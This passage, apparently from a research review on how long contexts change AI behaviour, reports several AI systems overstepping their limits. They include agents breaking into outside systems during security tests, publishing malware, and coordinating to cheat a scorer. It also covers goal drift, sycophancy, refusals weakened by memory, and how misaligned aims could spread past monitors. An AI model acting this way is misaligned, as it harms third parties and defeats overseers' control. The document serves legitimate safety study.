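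If the divergence were just independent noise around a fixed level, the fitted line would have a slope of exactly −1 and explain half of the variation in the changes. For the 70B model, the slope was −1.05 and the line explained 49%, so the data give no sign of accumulation, but they don't require a force that pulls the model back either. An eight-turn conversation provides only seven changes, and the values missed the line by about 4 points on average, so a slow rise of half a point per turn would be hard to see.

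The evidence on reminders is mixed. Dongre and colleagues report that reminders lower the equilibrium, and the estimate for the 8B model fell from 20.4 to 17.6. But the slope in that fit is −2.444, which is too steep for the fitted equation to settle. Starting from 18, it gives 16.9, 18.5, 16.3 and 19.5, moving further from the equilibrium each time. For the 70B model, the estimated equilibrium rose from 14.8 to 15.7. The customer-service results are more convincing. Reminders at the fourth and seventh turns cut the average divergence by 6% to 12% in all three models. Another model rated how well they kept to their goals, and its ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

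Those ratings also show that behaviour can be stable at a poor level. Because GPT-4.1 read the same conversation as the tested model, the measure would miss any drift that both models shared.

In Leins and colleagues' study, scores were still falling at turn 28. They see no contradiction with Dongre and colleagues' results, because they measured distance from a character's early behaviour, while Dongre and colleagues measured distance from another model. They also suggest that a customer-service agent's questions keep bringing up the customer's goal, whereas the friend in their own study never mentions the student's assigned character. If that is right, how far a model drifts depends partly on whether anyone keeps bringing up the model's goal or character. Dongre and colleagues distinguish losing relevant context from departing from intended values, and they measured only the loss of context.

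### Beliefs after arguing and reading

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to the same question before and after a task. Some models debated another model for ten rounds about moral dilemmas or about whether to answer a risky request. Others read political books and documents of up to 80,000 words, or researched a topic online, then answered survey questions on issues such as gun control.

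The researchers also tested whether models' actions changed. A model might have to choose between tools that each implied an opinion, as booking a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism. Another model judged which side the choice favoured. The table shows how often answers and actions changed.

| Model | Debate: answers | Debate: actions | Reading: answers | Reading: actions | Research: answers | Research: actions |
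|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 24.7% |

GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers when another model tried to persuade it with factual information. In tests of persuasion at different lengths, answers mostly changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A tester who only asked a model for its opinions could miss later changes in its actions.

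Some of these changes are probably random noise. Only 1.7% of GPT-5's answers changed after research, which puts a rough upper limit on the noise, so chance cannot explain much of the 13.5% that changed after reading. Its actions, however, changed about as often after research as after reading, so there is little sign that the long texts themselves affected what it did.

The debate figures do not show that GPT-5 became less safe half the time. For the risky requests, Geng and colleagues chose cases in which one of the two models complied and the other refused. They also noticed that Claude's refusals tended to convince its partner that a request was harmful, so some of GPT-5's changes may have been towards caution. Changing one's mind is also not always a fault, especially after hearing relevant facts.

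Changes in a model's answers after reading are better evidence of a change in belief, because the model has no opponent to please. Models' answers moved towards the politics of whatever they had read. To find out why, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most relevant to each question. On a smaller set of texts and questions, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative material with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. The researchers concluded that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. But Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers when it read only those 200 sentences, so either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text seems to be enough to change its answers.

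### Agreement, and models that pull each other along

A model that concedes a debate may have changed its belief, or it may just be going along with its partner, which is a form of sycophancy. Anthropic tests for sycophancy by having one Claude model play a user for dozens of exchanges and another grade the transcript. The three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions.

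The 4.5 models did much worse at changing course in real conversations that older models had begun. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. It attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushback, which users sometimes found excessive. The results still suggest that a model that rarely starts flattering people can continue flattery that is already in its context.

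Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates with no human participant on 20 controversial topics, either between two copies of one model or between different models. They turned each reply into a vector that represents its content and style. Copies of the same model began with similar replies and moved towards endings typical of that model. This also happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing sides, and when the researchers repeated selected runs.

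In support, Ko and Geiping report a separation score above one for every model. That adds nothing, because the score cannot be below one. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endings by the spread of the first model's endings. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the spreads and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ the centres, the score is

$$\frac{W_A+W_B+\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A}=1+\frac{W_B+\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A}.$$

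Two models with identical endings would score 2, and four of the eight published scores are below that. The repeated runs are better evidence.

When different models debated, they moved towards each other, but unequally. Claude Haiku changed little and pulled its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily towards its partners. Ko and Geiping also cite a 2025 Anthropic report in which over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made mostly of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm. The Bayesian argument that a model should not drift steadily in text it writes itself does not rule this out, because each copy receives the other's words as if a user had written them.

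These changes in style and subject are not necessarily harmful. Other research on the Assistant Axis, a direction in models' internal activity, links this kind of drift more closely to models losing the assistant's character.

### The missing human

In most of these experiments, no person took part.

| What changed | Who measured it | Who or what the model was responding to |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Leins and colleagues | A DeepSeek model playing a friend |
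| Following instructions | Dongre and colleagues | Scripted requests, or a customer-service agent |
| Stated beliefs and tool choices | Geng and colleagues | Another model, or texts |
| Agreement with the user | Anthropic | A Claude model playing a user, or old conversations with real users |
| Style and content of debate | Ko and Geiping | A copy of itself, or another model |
| Refusals and care in a crisis | OpenAI and Anthropic | Difficult test conversations, some based on real ones |

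A simulated user lets researchers run a thousand conversations, but the simulated user can drift too. In Dongre and colleagues' customer-service task, it was the simulated customer that drifted. If an assistant changes while talking to such a customer, either of them could be the cause. Conversations in which models trade compliments until they run out of words may also be weak evidence about conversations with people, who get bored, change the subject or leave.

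Simulations could understate the danger too. A person in distress may return to the same chat for weeks and bring up details that no simulation script includes. OpenAI estimates failure rates in real traffic, but only about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Its published rates also do not separate long chats from short ones.

People who talk to a chatbot for six hours differ from those who ask it one question, so comparing long and short real chats would not show whether the conversation itself changed the model's behaviour. A better test would put the same risky request at the end of a real long conversation, at the end of unrelated text of the same length, and on its own. If refusals weakened equally after both long texts, length would be the likely cause. If they weakened only after the conversation, developers would need to look at what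 the user and the model had said.

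## Do agents drift as their own actions fill the context?

In a chat, a person writes part of the context and can steer the model back at any point. Most of an agent's context is its own earlier reasoning and actions, along with their results. In one coding session that researchers studied, the user sent 1,242 messages and the agent took 9,643 steps, nearly eight for each message.

An agent can therefore supply its own many-shot prompt. If it makes a bad decision at step 40 and sticks to it, by step 240 its context holds 200 examples of an assistant acting on that decision. The agent might also notice that things are going badly and change its approach, so a long record of its own work could make its behavior better or worse.

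### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

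Longer runs are more likely to contain a mistake even if the error rate is constant. At 99% accuracy per turn, about half of all runs would contain a mistake by turn 69. But accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a wrong total carried forward does not explain the decline.

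The cause could have been the length of the context or the errors in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's history so that a chosen share of its earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfectly accurate. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were less affected by length, but errors in their history still lowered their accuracy.

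Such feedback does not have to run away. Suppose a model's error rate is

$$e=e_0+bf,$$

where $e_0$ is its rate with a clean history, $f$ is the share of errors in its history and $b$ measures how strongly it copies them. In a long run $f$ approaches $e$, so the rate settles at $e_0/(1-b)$. If $e_0$ is 1%, a model with $b=0.5$ settles at 2% and one with $b=0.9$ at 10%. The experiment shows that $b$ is above zero for these models on this task.

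The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models that reason before answering, which were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their old answers when reasoning about new ones, which could also explain the result. This second explanation is less reassuring for agents, because they usually have to build on their earlier work. For models that did not reason, deleting old turns reduced the effect, while an instruction to check each answer did not eliminate it.

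### Returning to a goal after a detour

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, in which an agent moves away from the goal in its instructions, rather than failures of ability such as a wrong sum. Their agents ran a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and each quarter the agent used tools to buy and sell stocks. Some stocks served this goal and the others served a rival one, such as profit, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing. If an agent put 80% of its available money into stocks that served its goal in an undisturbed run and 60% in a test run, its drift score was 0.2.

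Emails and news articles that favoured the rival goal could cause drift on their own. When the prompt simply stated the goal of maximising profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" reduced these scores significantly in all four models.

Agents found it harder to return to their original goal after pursuing a different one. In another test, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit for a while as a means to its environmental goal, and then to switch back. By then its context was full of its own profit-seeking. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, including some in which the profit-seeking phase took up over 90,000 tokens. Agents were worse at selling the wrong stocks they already held than at avoiding new ones.

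Arike and colleagues then changed parts of the detour to find out what caused the drift. When they replaced the whole detour with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the instructions explains little. When they kept the users' messages but replaced the agent's actions with random text, drift rose with the number of such turns. They took this as a sign that agents copy the pattern in their context. This is weak evidence about goals, because an agent that copies random text can't call its tools and so gets the highest drift score without pursuing any goal.

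The models also continued each other's transcripts. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a detour that Claude had carried out, and Claude bought some wrong stocks for the first time when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and Claude remained much better than GPT-4o mini in both cases.

### Drift that one agent inherits from another

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with newer models. Over 30 quarters of pressure from emails and news, only GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably. The researchers then gave each newer model, as its own history, a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and let it continue for ten quarters.

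Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Models that reasoned before acting were more resistant, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini often identified the right goal in their reasoning and still failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the inherited transcript contained a detour of 32 quarters. The others spent new money on the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

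A model that passes the ordinary test can therefore fail when it starts from a bad history. But in the first of these tests, that history was a single transcript from an old model, and the results varied a good deal between runs. Obedience to the system prompt also didn't reliably predict resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B was better than most models at following the system prompt when a user's message contradicted it, yet it was among the quickest to inherit drift.

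Another test used each model's own history. The model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers edited the system prompt to make its goal minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude mostly did too when it could reason first. The edit left no trace in the conversation, so the context appeared to show an agent that had ignored its instructions for 15 quarters without anyone objecting. This may have made pursuing profit look like the accepted reading of the prompt.

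Results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered well from an inherited transcript in this task, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. It is odd to count this as good behaviour, because a drift score measures obedience to the instructed goal and many people would prefer the agent to drift in this case.

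### Real coding sessions

Simulated funds allow tight control but don't resemble most work that agents do. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions from 29 people who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI for *ContextEcho*. At several points in a session, they copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length.

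A typical question was "What's your favorite programming language?" After filler, a model might answer that it has no preferences, while after a real coding session it might name Python and praise its quick feedback. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual manner of an AI assistant. The researchers tested 23 models on a single Claude Code session, the one with 9,643 steps, and 17 of them scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session than after filler.

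The drift usually began early, almost immediately in some models and after tens of steps in others. Across all the sessions, it was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Compaction made little difference on average, changing the score gap by −0.03 points over 169 compactions. In the session with 23 models, drift in four Claude models increased after a compaction about as often as it decreased, so larger changes in both directions could be cancelling out in the average.

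These results are weak evidence about the effect of an agent's own actions. All 23 models read histories that a Claude agent had produced, so the experiment did not test how any of these models drifts in its own work. Shuffled histories and histories from unrelated sessions had similar effects, which suggests that the models were reacting to coding work in general. The effect also depended on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points, but some other judges found a gap in the opposite direction.

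An agent that says it likes Python has not changed its goals either. The real session did cause some practical problems. After it, the four Claude models more often broke an instruction to output one command and nothing else, and several models from other companies wrote much longer answers. But when a model continued the same coding task, the real history made its tool calls more accurate because it contained the file names and error messages the task required.

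### The Mythos 5 incident

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered outside computer systems during security tests. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to obtain hidden text from a fictional company's computers. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

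Over the course of 1,881 actions, with no person intervening, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python code. Fifteen outside machines installed it. The model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Throughout the run, the model treated the internet as a simulation in its reasoning. To find out whether it could recognise signs of the real internet, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to a separate instance of Mythos 5, without the rest of the context. These instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the run itself, the model clearly described the results that way in about 1% of its actions, described them as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in 27%.

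The gap shows that context changed the model's judgement, but the model's own actions are not the only possible cause. The separate instances had not read a prompt saying there was no internet access, and they had to answer a direct question that the model in the run could ignore.

A second test avoids both problems. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems.

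| Point in the run | Answers that acknowledged possible real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Soon after it chose its plan, at about action 70 | about 88% |
| Until about action 170 | about 60% |
| Action 250 until the first compaction, at about action 870 | about 5% to 25% |
| After the first compaction, including when it published the package | near 0% |
| After the second compaction, at about action 1,690 | about 40%, then about 30% |

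The most likely cause of the fall is the model's own growing record of actions and explanations. The original instructions cannot explain it, since the model had them from the start. Most of the tool results pointed towards the real internet, which should have made the model more worried.

The two compactions had opposite effects, and Anthropic does not explain why. The first summary may have recorded the simulation as an established fact and left out the doubts the model had expressed along the way. The later summary may have reopened the question by leaving out the arguments that had settled it. This is a guess based on two compactions in one run, but an operator could not have relied on either to restore the model's earlier caution.

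### A reminder that lost its force

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued its harmful actions mainly because it had already started them. To test this, Anthropic went back to points near those actions, edited the context, and resampled the model's continuation many times. One edit added a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
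|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. Three turns add little text to a run of this length, so it is very unlikely that the model missed the reminder because of the extra text. Most of the fall came with the first turn. Part of the reason may be that only a message at the very end of the context calls for a response. The inserted reminder also probably sat above turns from the original run, so the model would have seen a history in which it had ignored the reminder.

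In other edits, Anthropic added signs that a system was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate at which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting this way because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it do so less often. Only a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet clearly changed what the model did. With that line added, the model never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

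Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any one of these rates, because its edits and simulated tool results could not reproduce the original environment exactly. The replays also started in the middle of a run, so some of the bad behaviour may have been a continuation of what the transcript already contained. Language models graded most of the results, and people could not check them all. The rates also differed between tests. At the point where the model committed to its plan, it acted outside the environment about 45% of the time in one test and went ahead about 77% of the time in another.

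### Learning, consistency or disposition

In the reminder test, only the context differed between conditions, so the reminder's fading effect is a case of in-context learning in the broad sense. It is less clear whether the model learned anything. It could have picked up new information, such as that its earlier steps had worked and nobody had objected, or it could have been continuing a pattern. Training could also have given it a disposition to finish tasks no matter what, which an impossible exercise brought out.

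The running totals are the best evidence that models continue patterns for their own sake. A wrong total gives no information about which number a word stands for, so a model that does worse after seeing one has not learned anything useful from it. A supporter of the selection view could reply that the model has learned that it is playing a careless assistant. Both explanations predict the same result here.

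A disposition from training also matters a lot for Mythos 5. Anthropic had other models continue from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan. It also built a simulation of the exercise and ran each model through it from the beginning.

| Model | Did not go ahead on the next turn of Mythos 5's run | Took a severely harmful action in a fresh simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | about 23% | 82% |
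| Opus 4.8 | about 80% | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 85% | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 31% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 12% |

The models behaved very differently with the same history in their contexts, so the history alone was not enough to cause the behaviour. Mythos 5 did serious harm in most of the fresh runs, so it did not need that particular history either. The rates in the last column are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. When the models concluded that they were in a simulation, they were right.

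A training experiment gives similar evidence. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version that split off midway through training and got more practice at tasks where the right response to an obstacle was to give up. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the version with extra practice averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1.

A second Mythos 5 incident strengthens the case for a disposition. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports on two reviews published that October. During a UK government test in July, the model had tried and failed to get malicious code into a real software project. In replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. It continued even when the context included a statement that its target was a real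 person with no connection to the test. In the PyPI incident, a plain statement of that kind had stopped it from taking its original route.

A disposition can explain why one model starts acting harmfully more often than another, but the reminder test concerns what happens after it starts. In another incident from Anthropic's assessment, an unreleased research model broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. In replays from that moment, it backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 50% chance of having stopped after about 120 actions and a 90% chance after about 400. But if continuing makes a model more likely to continue again, the chance of stopping would shrink each time, and the attack could last as long as the session. Anthropic does not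 know which is closer to the truth. The reminder that lost half its effect in two turns suggests that an agent's decisions to continue are not independent.

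## Can misalignment that arises in one session spread to others?

Ending the session would stop an agent that keeps attacking, unless it has left something behind for other sessions to read. Agents often save notes, edit shared code and send messages that other instances of the model (separate runs with the same weights) read later. If one instance picks up a harmful aim from an unusual context, others might pick it up from this text.

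Text can pass on information, such as a password or a method, which the reader uses for aims it already has. It can also pass on a disposition, so that the reader starts to pursue something it otherwise would not have. Misalignment spreads only in the second case, although information can do just as much damage if the readers are already inclined to misuse it.

### How a rare aim could become common

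Alex Mallen thinks that spread after release is the most plausible way for a model to become consistently misaligned in the near future, meaning that it works against its overseers in most contexts. He makes the argument in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026):

1. A model with mostly good aims takes on misaligned ones in a few rare contexts, for example when someone gives it an unusually ambitious task in the real world.
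2. Some of these aims are long-term and depend on having influence. An instance with such an aim has a reason to make other instances share it, because they would then work towards it too.
3. Shared files, messages and memory let the instance reach the others. Instances might also copy the aim from each other's work without any of them intending it.
4. The aim becomes common in use, although it was too rare to show up in tests.

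In Mallen's scenario, the model never has to deceive its testers, because it really does behave well in the contexts they try. A model that had hidden its aims since training, by contrast, would need to recognise tests and behave well in nearly all of them.

An earlier Redwood Research post, *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), describes a hypothetical model that sometimes dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does nothing serious about this, but occasionally it saves a note urging later instances to care more about AI welfare. As the notes build up, later instances might come to care enough to sabotage the training of future models. Mallen, who wrote the post, called the risk speculative at the time because nobody had seen a clear case.

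The rarity of a misaligned aim matters less if the aim can spread. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one session in 100,000 develops the aim by itself. A test of 3,000 sessions would have a 97% chance of finding no cases, while a million sessions in use would produce about ten. Suppose also that each affected session leaves a note that 50 other sessions read. If 1% of readers adopt the aim, each case leads to half a new case on average, and the chain dies out after about two cases in total. If 4% do, each case leads to two more on average, and the chain's tenth round alone adds about a thousand. An aim that makes an instance write more notes, or more persuasive ones, would spread faster.

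A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* doubted that power-seeking aims would emerge after release. The commenter argued that reinforcement learning selects among behaviours more intensely than agents select among text memories, and probably less benignly. If training has not produced a power-seeking model, selection among memories is unlikely to. The commenter thought this argument would be less convincing if a developer worked hard to prevent such aims in training and did nothing about them afterwards. The argument also implies that the first faults to spread would be ones developers had already seen in training.

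### Anthropic's reply and Mallen's answer

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used widely internally and had released to a small number of customers. Section 5.5.3 considers a case in which an instance encounters information that brings out misaligned aims, then tries to pass those aims to other sessions. It could do so by editing code, sending internal messages or asking users to post something online. These channels all carry text, and automated monitors or employees watch them.

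Anthropic thinks someone would probably notice if a large piece of such text reached hundreds of instances over a few days. The first attempts would also probably either fail to spread far or cause misbehaviour that was easy to detect, so the company would have some warning. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to a single session that continues after compaction.

Anthropic limits this claim to attacks that take days and to damage that people can undo. It accepts that monitoring is weaker on the open internet, but considers the risk there low because few customers had the model. It says that no assessment can cover every situation where a model might become misaligned. To reduce this gap, it included real internal use in its tests, so the remaining risk comes mainly from new kinds of use. Anthropic rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

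Mallen largely agrees with this assessment and considers spread quite unlikely with current models. But he objects that Anthropic's reassurance depends on Mythos Preview being bad at planning and carrying out long, stealthy projects. He expects this limitation to disappear soon, and Anthropic would then need a different argument. He found no comparable discussion of spread in the documents that Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Meta had published about their recent models.

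One alternative argument is that earlier models did not spread misaligned aims, so a slightly more capable model probably won't either. Mallen finds this weak because greater ability is what would make spread possible. Another argument is that attempts will come at random moments, so most will fail and alert the developer. He replies that an instance with a long-term aim might wait for a good opportunity. An instance that cares only about its current task cannot wait, and might take more risks.

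Mallen also points out that Anthropic never returns to spread in its later sections, including its overall assessment. He wants the company to consider whether a model's motives change during use, instead of assuming that its initial motives are representative.

### Grok and the spiral personas

Mallen's main real example is Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, which often called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts for a period in July 2025. According to Mallen, a stray character trait spread because Grok's posts influenced later instances. If so, the posts passed on a disposition, because the name contains no useful information but suggests a character to play. This is plausible because Llama took on Hitler's identity from facts in its context in an experiment by Berczi and colleagues.

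However, the same behaviour in many sessions could have a common cause. Instances of a chatbot share their weights and standing instructions, and many users may provoke them in similar ways. To show that the trait spread, someone would have to compare instances that had read the earlier posts with instances that had not. Mallen mentions the case only briefly and offers no such comparison. He also gives no evidence that Grok had a long-term aim, so the case only weakly supports his overall argument.

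The "spiral personas" that Adele Lopez describes in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* are clearer evidence of transmission. According to the summary in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, these chatbot characters persuade users to bring them back in many other chats. Users also share "seed prompts" that help other people call up the same character, and paste descriptions of it online. A seed prompt passes on a disposition, because its purpose is to make another session act as the character.

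Here people do the copying, so the spread stops if they lose interest. Subramani and colleagues expect aims to spread more easily between agents that share a memory, because no person would have to pass them on.

This could happen without the characters planning it. Suppose a thousand chats each produce an odd character, and ten of them happen to ask users to share them. Other people are most likely to meet those ten. This supports a weaker version of Mallen's second step, in which aims that encourage copying become more common even if no instance thinks strategically. It also means that the characters people find online are a poor guide to how often chatbots produce them.

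### The agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must attack a program through a particular flaw, and OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents influenced one another. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI, where they had access to about 1,300 transcripts over six days.

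About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the program they thought would score them. On 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and others joined in, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

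METR had AI agents look for motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
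| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The most common motives concerned the test itself, so the messages seem mainly to have given information to agents that already wanted to cheat. The message board's history supports this. Agents had used an earlier board in June, and OpenAI erased its messages on 6 July. New agents started running on the evening of 7 July and were leaving each other messages within a day. They could not have read the old board, so their tendency to cheat and seek each other out must have come from their training or the task.

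Still, some agents' reasoning shows that their peers influenced them by more than sharing information. One recognised that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue, giving as its reasons "task impossible, peers doing it". Others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to find out something useful to the group. One of them tried to delay its experiment by two hours, but decided to go ahead after another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result could save hundreds of others.

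The task gave these agents no reason to care about each other's scores, so the messages had apparently changed what they were working towards. This is the best evidence in the report that a disposition spread. But the agents may already have been inclined to cooperate. One researcher told METR that they had been trained to work with other agents in some cases. If so, they might have taken a request on the board as an ordinary instruction.

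Agents could also restrain one another. An agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

METR could distinguish copying from independent invention in the case of mailboxes, which were directories where agents could receive messages. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, and another apparently had the same idea independently about five hours later. In the next clear case, the agent had looked at an existing mailbox and decided to follow the convention.

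A researcher could test the decision to join the attack in a similar way by replaying the moment before an agent joined, keeping the technical information in its context but removing any sign that other agents approved or were taking part. METR could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had withdrawn it. The investigators also had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents that made mistakes, and they did not check the counts in the table carefully.

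The case supports one part of Anthropic's reply, since the messages were text and investigators could read them afterwards. But it also shows how fast a group of agents can change what it is doing, because most of the activity on the board concerned Hugging Face less than 12 hours after the first successful break-in. People who needed a few days to notice would have been too late. The comparison is imperfect because this happened during a test at another company, not in everyday internal use.

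The agents' aim was also limited to the test, so Mallen's second step, in which an instance recruits others because it has a long-term aim, played little part. The fault that spread most visibly was cheating on a score. This problem is familiar from training, as we would expect if the commenter is right.

### What agents learn from their own memories

The agents at Hugging Face wrote to each other on purpose. Memory saved during ordinary work can also change how an agent behaves later, even if the agent never meant to influence another session.

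In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of ordinary programming problems three times and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. Without the strategies, it refused 99.4% of the time and produced working harmful code 0.6% of the time. With them, it refused 54.4% of the time and produced working harmful code 20.6% of the time. In the remaining quarter of cases, it didn't refuse but also didn't produce working harmful code.

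The memories came from harmless work, so they gave the agent no harmful aim to adopt. They may have put the agent in the habit of solving whatever coding problem came next, or the extra text alone may have weakened its refusals. Shao and colleagues compared the strategies with an empty memory. A third condition with unrelated text of the same length would help separate these explanations.

Their second experiment used memories that recorded which actions had earned good feedback. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history and a new request. In more than 60% of the cases, models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had scored well, at the expense of users or the company. GPT-5 did this least often and Gemini most often. In one case, Gemini reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.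 These memories did shift the agents towards chasing good feedback, which is in-context reward hacking across sessions. But because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the rate does not show how often real memories would have this effect.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) later tested what happens as an agent's memory grows. They first ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one Enron employee's mailbox, from a period when the company was heading for collapse. The number of unsafe replies rose, but it also rose for an agent with no memory. The emails had become more sensitive, so counting unsafe replies was not enough to isolate the effect of memory.

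To isolate the effect of memory, they saved copies of an agent's memory after different numbers of tasks and asked the same set of questions with each copy, without storing the answers. They also asked every question with no memory. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and the unsafe content could have come from what the agent retrieved. If $\ell$ is the number of earlier tasks, the rate is

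$$q(\ell)=\frac{\text{questions with a memory-induced violation after }\ell\text{ tasks}}{\text{all questions asked}}.$$

The questions never change, so a steady rise in $q(\ell)$ suggests that the memory is the cause. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found an upward trend in office assistants with eight kinds of memory system, and also in agents such as OpenClaw that can use a computer's files and tools. The order of the earlier tasks mattered less than what the agent had accumulated. Some questions were chosen because they had caused trouble in a trial run, so the rates are higher than they would be in normal use, but randomly chosen questions showed the same trend.

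Most of the office assistants' failures involved using information where it didn't belong. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice used one patient's records to answer another patient with the same illness. In another, an assistant summarised two employees' severance payments as a range of £15,000 to £25,000, then promised a third employee £20,000. The assistants had not acquired new aims, and a model with good aims could make the same mistakes.

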